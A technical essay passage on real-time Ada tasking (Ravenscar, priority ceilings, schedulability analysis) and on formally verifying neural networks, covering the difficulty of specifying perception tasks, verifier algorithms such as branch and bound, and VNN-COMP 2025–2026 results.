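For a circular wait, Wheels would have to enter Vehicle while Camera was inside Obstacle. On one processor, Wheels would first have to interrupt Camera, which it can't do because no task that uses Obstacle has a priority above Obstacle's ceiling. A task with priority 12 could interrupt Camera, but such a task can't use either object.

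Ada's rule simplifies an earlier protocol from *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990). In that protocol, Camera keeps its own priority at first, so Wheels does interrupt it and requests Vehicle, which is free. The system refuses the request because Wheels's priority is not higher than the ceiling of Obstacle, which Camera holds. Wheels is suspended before it holds either object, and Camera inherits Wheels's priority until it has finished with both. Sha and colleagues proved that this prevents deadlock. They also proved that a task that doesn't suspend itself waits for at most one stretch of locked work by lower-priority tasks, however many objects they share.

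### When the guarantee holds

The Ada Reference Manual's *Priority Ceiling Locking* guarantees freedom from deadlock only on a single processor, and only for deadlocks that involve only protected procedures and functions. The guarantee does not cover an operation that makes an external call to its own protected object.

Tasks that wait for each other's signals are therefore not covered. In an example from AdaCore's documentation, two tasks take turns using two suspension objects, which are on/off signals that a task can wait for. Each task waits for its own signal and then switches on the other's. GNATprove verifies that no two tasks wait for the same signal. But both signals are initially off, so unless other code switches one on, both tasks wait forever.

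A task must also never pause while it is inside a protected object, because lower-priority tasks could then run and enter the same object. Both profiles require the running program to detect such a pause and raise Program_Error. Burns and colleagues note an exception for waiting outside Ada, for example in an operating system call or in code imported from another language.

On two processors, priorities no longer stop the tasks from running at the same time. Camera can enter Obstacle on one processor while Wheels enters Vehicle on the other. If each then waits for the other's object, the program deadlocks even though both ceilings are correct. Burns and Wellings, in *Locking Policies for Multiprocessor Ada*, describe a common remedy in which each object has a number and a task may enter only objects with a higher number than any it already holds. A circle of waiting tasks then cannot form,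 because at least one task would have to be waiting for an object with a lower number than one it holds.

The ceilings can serve as these numbers. Tucker Taft, who led the design of Ada 95, pointed out in a newsgroup discussion that ceilings give some protection against deadlock if each lock has a different one. If Obstacle has ceiling 10 and Vehicle has 11, Camera may still enter Vehicle while inside Obstacle. Wheels runs at priority 11 while inside Vehicle, so it may not enter Obstacle from there. The programmer has to move that call to after Wheels leaves Vehicle.

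Ruiz explains in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that AdaCore's current run-time library fixes each task to one processor. Tasks on different processors that need the same object enter it in order of arrival. With n processors, a task waits for at most n − 1 others. If there are four processors and each operation takes up to 50 microseconds, the longest wait is 150 microseconds. This calculation assumes that every task eventually leaves the object, so nested calls still need a fixed order.

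### Who checks what

Most of the profile's restrictions are visible in the program text. A program that declares a rendezvous or creates a task inside a subprogram never gets as far as running. Some errors depend on how the tasks behave, and there Ada's division between compile time and run time reappears, with GNATprove moving the detection forward:

| Error | In a running Ravenscar program | GNATprove, before the program runs |
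|---|---|---|
| A task calls an object whose ceiling is below the task's priority | Program_Error | Proof obligation |
| A task pauses inside a protected object | Program_Error | Flow analysis |
| A second task waits at the same entry | Program_Error | Flow analysis |
| A task comes to an end | Depends on the compiler | Reports any path to the end of the task |
| Two tasks share an unprotected variable | Erroneous execution | Flow analysis |

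To check priority ceilings, GNATprove determines which tasks and objects might call which protected objects, according to AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization*. For each pair, it creates a proof obligation that the caller's priority is no higher than the ceiling of the object it calls. Flow analysis can also raise false alarms, for example by flagging two tasks that could call the same entry but would never do so at the same time.

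These results depend on GNATprove analyzing every caller. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* therefore allows SPARK code to call an entry only if every other caller is also in SPARK and a single GNATprove run analyzes them all.

### What the restriction costs

Burns and colleagues consider it infeasible to analyse the timing of programs that use all of Ada's tasking features. Ravenscar's designers removed the features that prevented the guarantees they wanted, much as SPARK removes most aliasing. This made it possible to prove, for programs within the subset, a property that no tool could establish for every Ada program.

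Programmers can imitate some of the features the profile removes. For instance, they can replace task creation with a pool of tasks that stay dormant until the program needs them. AdaCore warns that such workarounds move complexity from the run-time library into the application, where someone has to analyse it again. A project that needs many workarounds probably shouldn't use the profile. The profile's restrictions make the run-time library small enough to certify. Ruiz puts the core of AdaCore's library at about 11,000 lines of Ada and 1,000 of assembly code.

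### A traffic light and its deadlines

AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2015) uses the example of a pedestrian crossing to demonstrate the checks. A protected object holds the state of five lamps, the time of the last change and a flag. The task `Check_The_Time` sets the flag when the current phase has lasted 2 seconds if it has a yellow light, or 15 seconds if it doesn't. The task `Change_The_Lights` waits at an entry until the flag is set, then switches to the next phase.

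GNATprove finds no possible data race because the tasks share data only through the protected object, and no possible deadlock because the tasks' default priority is below the object's default ceiling. If a programmer gave a task a priority above the object's ceiling, GNATprove would report it.

The published program still has a timing problem on a single processor. Check_The_Time loops without pausing, and both tasks have the same priority. Under either profile, a running task gives way only to a task of higher priority, so once Check_The_Time starts, Change_The_Lights would never run again and the lights would change at most once. Adding a pause to the loop solves this, but neither the ceiling protocol nor GNATprove's checks would have revealed the problem.

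Whether tasks finish on time is the subject of schedulability analysis, which Ravenscar makes possible but does not perform. Burns and colleagues give a formula for the longest time R that a task can take to respond:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

C is the longest computing time the task needs, and B is the longest it may have to wait for a lower-priority task inside a protected object. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs once every Tⱼ and needs Cⱼ each time. The brackets mean rounding up. Since R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The computing times come from measurement or a separate analysis of the code.

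Suppose Wheels runs every 10 milliseconds and takes 2, while Camera runs every 50, takes 20 and must finish within 30. Camera has the lowest priority, so its B is zero. The calculation gives 24, then 26, then 26 again, so Camera meets its deadline. If Camera takes 25 milliseconds instead, the result is 33. The processor would be idle 30% of the time and the tasks could not deadlock, but the distance to the obstacle could arrive 3 milliseconds late.

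## The case for treating learned components the same way, and the missing specification

Engineers who want a neural network to control a car's brakes could try to copy Ada's division of labour. Before the car goes on sale, they would prove as much as they can about the network, and they would leave the rest to checks in the running car. The network is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Four things have to be true for the plan to work:

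1. Engineers can write down precisely the property that matters. In Ada they do this with types, ranges and contracts.
2. For a useful share of cases, a sound tool can settle before deployment whether the property holds. The Ada compiler does this for type errors, and GNATprove does it for most run-time checks.
3. The running system can detect the failures that remain, and it has a safe response available. In Ada, a failed check raises an exception and a handler takes over. Ariane 5's software detected its overflow, but its only response was to shut the unit down.
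4. When engineers retrain the network, they can keep the evidence or renew it at a reasonable cost. Ada programmers recompile and run GNATprove again, and contracts limit how much they have to prove anew.

Retraining usually changes all the weights at once, so a proof about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe verification as a one-time step that needs repeating only if the model changes. That helps less when developers retrain the network every month.

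The other three premises depend on premise 1. If nobody has written the property down, a tool cannot prove it, a run-time check cannot test the output against it, and engineers cannot tell whether a retrained network still does what the old one did.

### What the weights leave out

Ada's checks work because the programmer states some things twice, which is the redundancy that Steelman required. If a declaration and a calculation conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

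A trained network contains no second statement of what its output should be. Its weights determine an output for every possible image, including those it gets wrong. If one of the weights is 0.5, nothing in the network shows whether it should have been 0.4. When the braking network misjudges a distance, the inference code has still done its multiplications correctly, so a proof about that code would not reveal the error.

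The training data do record some of what the engineers intended, since each image is labelled with the correct distance. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) calls using data this way "data as specification". But unlike a contract, which applies to every input that meets its precondition, the labels apply only to the images in the data. Two networks can therefore give the same distances for all of those images and different distances for the next one the camera takes.

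A network verifier, a tool that tries to prove things about a trained function, therefore needs something more general. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form, where f is the trained function:

*For every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.*

P is a precondition on the input and Q is a postcondition on the output, as in an Ada contract. The difficulty is finding a P and a Q that express what the engineers want.

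### Rules that engineers can write

The simplest rule is an output range. P accepts every image, and Q requires the output to lie between 0 and 200. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), research on verifying networks has relied heavily on output ranges and robustness because nobody has to describe what the images show. But "every image" includes random patterns of pixels that no camera would produce. The same paper points out that static analysis of a deep perception network rarely achieves anything useful with a precondition this loose.

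Monotonicity requires that as an input increases, the output never moves in the wrong direction. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) gives the example of a network that approves loans. If two applicants differ only in income and the network approves the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too. In aviation, the European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last (*IPC Project ForMuLA*). According to Cofer (2023), the properties they checked included monotonicity. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists monotonicity in some inputs as a requirement for surrogate networks, which stand in for another model. These rules make sense because more income or more wear means something by itself, whereas one brighter pixel doesn't mean that an obstacle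 is nearer or farther away.

Robustness means that a small change in the input causes at most a small change in the output. Around a chosen input x̂, Cordeiro and colleagues define it as follows:

*For every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.*

The double bars measure distance, which for images is often the largest change in any single pixel. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 2. Then changing each pixel of that image by up to 0.01 can move the braking network's output by at most 2 metres. Researchers became interested in this property after finding that very accurate networks changed their answers when an image was altered too slightly for a person to notice. Cordeiro and colleagues compare robustness to a refinement type, a type narrowed by a condition, much as an Ada subtype is. They add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the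 rule covers images that are not in the data.

A network that sorts images into classes cannot be robust everywhere. If someone gradually redraws a 1 as a 7, the right answer has to change at some point, and two almost identical images then get different answers. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) concludes that it makes no sense to require robustness of such networks over the entire input domain. Researchers instead pick particular images and check a small region around each. Recent work such as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still defines the input specification this way.

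A network that returned 150 for every image would pass all three tests. Its output would be in range, would never move in the wrong direction, and would not change when the pixels did. The network would still be useless for braking, but the tests would miss this because none of them checks the output against where the obstacle is.

Sometimes engineers can write the complete rule. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort a list. The output must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, which is the contract a programmer would write for an ordinary sorting procedure.

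### A controller with five measured inputs

Rules about right and wrong outputs are also possible when the inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated a very large table of the best advice for each situation, then proposed saving memory by replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the early network verifiers, used these networks as its case study.

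Each network receives five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary. One of the system engineers' rules is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. "Directly ahead" becomes a direction close to 0 degrees, and "approaching" becomes a relative heading close to 180 degrees. With limits on the distance and the two speeds, P is a set of five intervals. People can argue about the exact limits, but it is clear which quantities are being limited. They can also look up the original table, which is a second record of what the designers wanted.

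Even so, rules about single outputs do not guarantee collision avoidance. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backwards from collisions for flights in which a series of advisories led to one. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They also made collisions easier to avoid by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

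The engineers' rules left out an important property, but Bak and Tran could still write it down as a requirement that the two aircraft never come that close, given the equations for how they move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such equations systematically. It proves that a system controlled by a network stays within the behaviour of an abstract model, which combines control decisions with physical motion. The requirement on the network then comes from the physical model, so engineers don't have to think of each rule separately. For controllers like these, premise 1 largely holds.

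### The distance to an obstacle in a picture

The braking network's requirement sounds just as simple. Its output should be within, say, 2 metres of the true distance to the obstacle. But the network's inputs are only brightness values, and no formula over them defines that distance. The obstacle might be a lorry in fog or a child half hidden behind a parked van, and the pixels in those two pictures have nothing obvious in common.

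Verification researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2025), Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu of NASA's Ames Research Center contrast the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" with the raw pixels a network receives. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren go further and call it impossible to specify correct pedestrian recognition in a form that a network verifier could analyse.

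Handwritten code can lack a full specification too. If a programmer wrote an Ada function to estimate distances from images, GNATprove might prove it free of run-time errors, but nobody could write a Platinum contract for it. A reviewer could at least read the code, though, and might notice that it assumed a flat road.

Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming a solution directly. If somebody had a formula that turned pixels into distances, the car could run the formula instead of the network. This argument does not apply to every task. Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, so a sorting network can have a simple and complete specification. But to check a distance against a picture, one has to find the obstacle and judge how far away it is, which is what the engineers trained the network to do.

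One way around this is to start from the scene instead of the picture. Suppose R is a procedure that turns a description of a scene s into an image, and d(s) is the distance in that scene. The rule is then:

*For every scene s, |f(R(s)) − d(s)| ≤ 2.*

Engineers know both R and d in a simulator, so Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose in *CAMUS* to build specifications from simulators. Serrano and colleagues tried something similar on a task close to the braking example, estimating the distance from a car to a lane marker. They took 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 black and white pixels, and trained a second network to produce such a picture from the distance and the car's angle. Their rule required the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance. They divided the possible distances and angles into 400 cells and used a solver to look for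 a proof or a counterexample in each.

A proof of this kind covers every picture that the second network can generate for that cell, an infinite set that testing could not cover. Any counterexample includes the distance and angle at which the estimate goes wrong. But the proof does not apply if a real camera captures worn paint or a shadow that the second network never produces. Serrano and colleagues accept this, and describe their results as correct only relative to the learned generator.

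*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also puts a second network into the specification, but uses it to recognise things. Engineers train it to detect stop signs, and the specification requires the driving network to slow the car whenever the second network detects one. The paper calls for training the two networks on different data, so that they don't make the same systematic errors, and suggests that regulators might supply reference networks. Mavridou and colleagues want to use a vision-language model, trained on a huge number of images with text, to decide whether a picture matches a description such as "on the path". They acknowledge that these models still perform poorly on complex spatial relationships, which a braking system depends on.

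The rules in these proposals are precise, but the key term in each is defined by the output of another trained network. Agreement between the two networks is evidence of correctness only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The same problem arose when Philipp's coding agents wrote both the SPARK code and its contract.

### Whether a partial specification is enough

Most verification of ordinary software is also partial, including SPARK's Silver level. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* notes that some partial specifications are especially valuable because they apply to every system. For example, a program that dereferences a null pointer is faulty whatever its purpose, so nobody has to write that rule down for each new program.

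Networks can benefit in the same way. If a verifier proved that the braking network's output is between 0 and 200 for every image, the range check in `Gap := Distance (Output)` could never fail, and the program would need no handler for that case. SPARK programmers can go beyond Silver by adding postconditions, but the next one worth adding for the braking network would require the distance to be correct, and nobody knows how to write that requirement.

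Robustness is not a substitute for this rule, although engineers can check it around images whose distance they know. If the network is right about an image and robust around it, it is nearly right about all the images in that small region. But if it returns 150 metres for an obstacle at 40, it may well return about 150 for every similar image and still meet the definition of robustness. The regions are also tiny. Geng and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the regions around the training images contained 0% of the test images. The region in which a verifier can prove robustness has to stop short of the nearest altered image that the network misclassifies, and another person's ordinary handwriting usually lies farther away than that.

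Geng and colleagues instead describe a class of images by the neurons that are active when the network processes them. For example, a network might activate much the same neurons for nearly every image of a 1. A verifier can then prove that the network answers "1" for every image that activates this pattern. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, which is far better coverage, but they come from the trained network, so they do not independently specify what is right. One test image fits the verified pattern for 1 although its label is 7. Geng and colleagues present it as a sign that labels can be imperfect, but only a person looking at the image can tell whether this label is wrong.

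Another suggestion is to put the specification at the level of the whole car. Seshia and colleagues do this for automatic emergency braking:

*At all times, if the car is moving, its distance from any object is greater than Δ.*

Δ is the minimum safe distance, and every term in the rule is physical. The rule needs some assumptions about other people, because a pedestrian who steps out just in front of a fast car will break it whatever the network does, but engineers can write those down too. It is harder to work out what the rule requires of the network. At 30 metres per second, the car in the braking example needs 90 metres to stop, so the network must not report much more than the true distance when an obstacle is about 90 metres away. This requirement is useful because it shows that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates and at what distances they matter most, but it still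 refers to the true distance. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level rule in earlier work, and they say these constraints show where to search for counterexamples and are not a specification of the network.

A defender of learned components can also point out that Ada programs have wrong or missing specifications. Ariane 5's specification left out the trajectory, and the agent-written SSH code passed its proofs with two items in the wrong order. Mavridou and colleagues note that requirement errors in conventional systems have caused catastrophic failures in operation. These are good reasons not to hold networks to a standard that no software meets. But in those cases, people could have written the missing rule once they knew about it. The Ariane engineers needed an upper and a lower limit on one number, and the order of the SSH items is in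 the published standard. If a braking network misjudges a white lorry against a bright sky, its makers can add such pictures to the training data and test it again, but they still can't write a rule that covers every lorry.

### A language problem or a missing specification

Cordeiro and colleagues see network verification as a challenge for programming language designers. They argue that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages for stating what to prove. Many verifiers read the VNN-LIB format, which lists limits on individual inputs and outputs. The definition of robustness fits on one line of mathematics, but for a small image it takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The original format also had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, so nobody could prove that a verifier interpreted a specification correctly.

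Cordeiro and colleagues want programmers to write rules in terms of the problem, such as speeds and distances, and have a compiler translate them for both verification and training. Two prototypes exist, CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR's specification language derives from WhyML, the language of the Why3 platform that GNATprove uses. Vehicle can pass a network's properties to Agda, a proof assistant, where engineers can use them in a proof about the larger system. As a more realistic near-term goal, Cordeiro and colleagues propose precise interfaces between existing tools, with SPARK as one model to follow.

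Part of this programme is already under way. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format a formal grammar, a type system and a formal meaning, with definitions checked for consistency in Agda. Verifiers had developed their own variants of the old version and could not read each other's files. A rule must now specify, for instance, whether a network's inputs are 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, much as an Ada programmer has to declare types. ONNX, the usual file format for the networks themselves, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so Roy and colleagues had to work around that gap.

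The opposing view is that the lack of specifications is a bigger problem than the lack of a language for writing them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also called for a high-level specification language, but described the lack of specifications for systems that learn from samples as the main hindrance. Girard-Satabin and colleagues attribute the absence of formal verification for perception partly to a lack of relevant properties, since nobody can formally specify which inputs are possible. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, adds that the benchmarks for network verifiers cover a narrow class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

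The two camps overlap, since Girard-Satabin is also one of Cordeiro's co-authors. They acknowledge in their joint paper that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. They describe the common workaround of using small regions around the training examples, the method that covered none of Geng's test images.

Cordeiro and colleagues have the stronger argument about ACAS Xu. The engineers know what they want, and a good language would help them state it briefly and connect it to a proof about the aircraft. But I think the opposing view is right about the braking network.

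A better language would let the programmer write `abs (Output - True_Distance) <= 2.0` and would check that both numbers are in metres. But the programmer would still have to define `True_Distance` as a function of the image, because no language can supply that definition.

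## Proving properties of a trained network before deployment

When engineers have a precise rule for a network, they can check it with a network verifier before deployment. The verifier takes the trained weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to determine whether the condition holds for every input in the region. A result of "proved" means that it does. The verifier may instead return a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. The third possible result is "unknown", usually because the verifier ran out of time or memory.

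GNATprove's results fall into the same three groups, but a network is easier to analyse than an Ada program in one respect. Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that most networks have no loops, and that in the rest the size of the input fixes the number of iterations. This means nobody has to write loop invariants. Networks are still hard to analyse because they have many neurons, and each ReLU can either pass its input on or output zero.

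An ordinary software verifier could also check the inference code, since it is a program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven such verifiers on 912 problems, allowing 900 seconds for each. Most runs ended without a verdict, and about 3% ended with a wrong one. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but reported a nonexistent fault 121 times. Researchers have therefore built specialized tools that exploit the simple structure of networks.

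### A small network by hand

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network with two neurons calculates how far apart their readings are:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the first neuron outputs 0.7, the second outputs 0, and y is 0.7. A verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Tests could cover only some of the possible pairs of readings, so the verifier calculates with the whole range at once.

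The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity might take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this doesn't prove the rule. It doesn't disprove it either, because y could equal 2 only if x₁ were both larger and smaller than x₂. Interval arithmetic doesn't detect this contradiction because it treats each neuron separately.

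The verifier can avoid this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every pair of readings, so y never exceeds 1 and the rule holds.

### Linear bounds, then branch and bound

Splitting becomes expensive in a network with thousands of neurons, so modern verifiers first try to calculate better bounds. Linear bound propagation limits each neuron by a straight-line expression in the inputs instead of by two fixed numbers. If the value z that enters a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

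ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

In the small network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. The first neuron therefore outputs at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the second at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1. The linear bounds prove the rule without splitting because they express both neurons in terms of the same inputs.

A verifier can choose the lower bound for each neuron, since any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, it proves only that y is at least x₁ − x₂, which could be −1. With the same slope for both, it proves y ≥ 0, the best possible lower bound. α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose current team is at the University of Illinois, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds, and the α in its name refers to this adjustment.

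The verifier still has to split the inputs into cases to prove some rules. The difference between two non-negative readings can never exceed their sum, so y ≤ x₁ + x₂ is true for every input. But the linear bound only gives y ≤ 1, which is too weak when both readings are 0 and the rule requires y ≤ 0. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives a short proof. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y is x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is at least 0. The other case works the same way.

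Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole input region and stops if they prove the rule. If they don't, it splits the problem in two and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or its time runs out. It can split the problem by whether a particular neuron is on or off, or by dividing the input region, which works well when the network has few inputs.

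*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' account of how α,β-CROWN works. The β refers to its method of feeding the conditions from each split back into the linear bounds. The tool runs on a graphics processor and can add constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. In 2025 its developers added a technique that removes the parts of a subproblem that the tool has already shown to be safe. For one kind of stability proof, this more than halved the problem size and running time.

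Most verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. They start from an input in the region and repeatedly change it in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the rule. This search can take a fraction of a second, and no proof is needed if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise a proof is still needed, because the search may have missed one.

### How hard the problem is

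Each split on a neuron can double the number of cases. Verifying a network with 300 ReLU neurons could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Branch and bound is useful because good bounds usually settle many cases at once.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists to a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

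*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that can be 0 or 1 and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for the only combination that makes this clause false, and 0 otherwise. If a network has one such neuron for each clause and subtracts all their outputs from 1, its result is 1 exactly when every clause is true. Further neurons reject inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that decides whether the output can reach 1 therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

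NP-completeness does not prove that verification must be slow, and nobody knows whether a fast method exists for every network. It also describes the hardest possible networks, and the ones engineers want to use may be much easier to verify. Engineers can find out by running verifiers on them.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Verification has progressed most on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network has 300 neurons, and engineers check them against ten rules. Four rules apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances, each consisting of one rule, one network and a time limit. When researchers first verified these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

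In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each instance. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. α,β-CROWN took about a third of a second for most counterexamples and less than 3 seconds for most proofs, though one of the hardest proofs took 12.9 seconds. Proving individual rules before deployment has become routine for controllers of this size with a handful of measured inputs.

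The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, since each is a specific encounter in which the network gives advice that violates a rule. Judging by the order in which Ladner and colleagues list the results, 39 of them concern a single rule, which only 6 of the 45 networks satisfy. Either the networks did not learn this rule in training or the rule is stricter than it needs to be, and engineers have to decide which. In a newer set of 50 monotonicity instances on ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample every time.

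All these rules concern single advisories, so the proofs don't rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found over whole flights.

### What the 2026 competition shows about larger networks

VNN-COMP, held annually since 2020, compares verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and got nothing for "unknown". The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

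α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and PyRAT third with 1,813.6. But the benchmarks differ so much that the overall percentage says little about any particular network. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of them:

| Benchmark | Weights and constants | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counter-examples | Unknown |
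|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

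The largest network in the table is VGG-16, which sorts photographs into classes, and α,β-CROWN proved every rule about it. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their instances remained unsettled, so a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 rules cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 rules in less than half a minute each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and only one other tool proved any of them.

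The number of neurons that can switch between on and off within the region matters more. If one pixel changes slightly, most of VGG-16's neurons probably stay as they were, and the verifier can treat them as fixed. The Relusplitter benchmark makes problems harder by rewriting a network so that more neurons can switch, without changing the function it computes. PyRAT settled every ACAS Xu instance but only 94 of the 120 instances in this benchmark, which includes some rewritten ACAS Xu networks.

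Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, pose an additional problem because they contain operations that, unlike ReLU, don't divide into two straight-line cases. To keep the task manageable, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers, which classify about 60% of images correctly in a test with ten classes. It also excludes the images that simple linear bounds could handle and nearly all those for which an attack could find a counterexample. The 123 proofs therefore cover difficult cases, and a random sample of images would probably have given a higher success rate.

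The road-sign networks show that an accurate network may not be robust. The two that take larger images recognise more than 95% of the German signs in their test data. For each network, the benchmark uses three images and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for none of the 45 combinations and found counterexamples for 36.

The generated-image benchmark is the most similar to the braking network. One network takes a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, and has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Serrano's lane-marker experiment used the same idea, but these networks have up to 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN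 settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. As in Serrano's experiment, the proofs apply only to images that the first network can draw.

The regions in such benchmarks are often very small. MetaRoom requires networks that recognise objects indoors to give the same answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a range that a camera in a moving car would leave immediately.

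### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by including the verifier's bounds in training, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Training this way makes the network less accurate. The Ravenscar Profile involves a similar trade-off, since it excludes some features of Ada to make programs easier to analyse.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much training a network to be provably robust can reduce its accuracy. One of its networks sorts small photographs into ten classes and is trained to resist changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. It classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% both correct and robust. A network with the same design, trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps, classifies 57% correctly, with proofs for only 35%. No car maker would accept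 a perception network with that accuracy, however much a verifier could prove about it. Even for networks trained in this way, 5% of 60,000 verification runs reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the competition, provides a baseline for judging the more advanced methods. It looks for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison isn't exact, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and scored on only 15 of the 24 benchmarks. Still, a team with modest equipment can expect to find many of a network's faults long before it can prove that the network has none.

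### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a large program and may itself contain errors. If it reports a false counterexample, this is only a nuisance, because engineers can expose the error by running the network on that input. A false proof is more dangerous because it could put an unsafe network into a car, and nothing in the verifier's answer would reveal the mistake.

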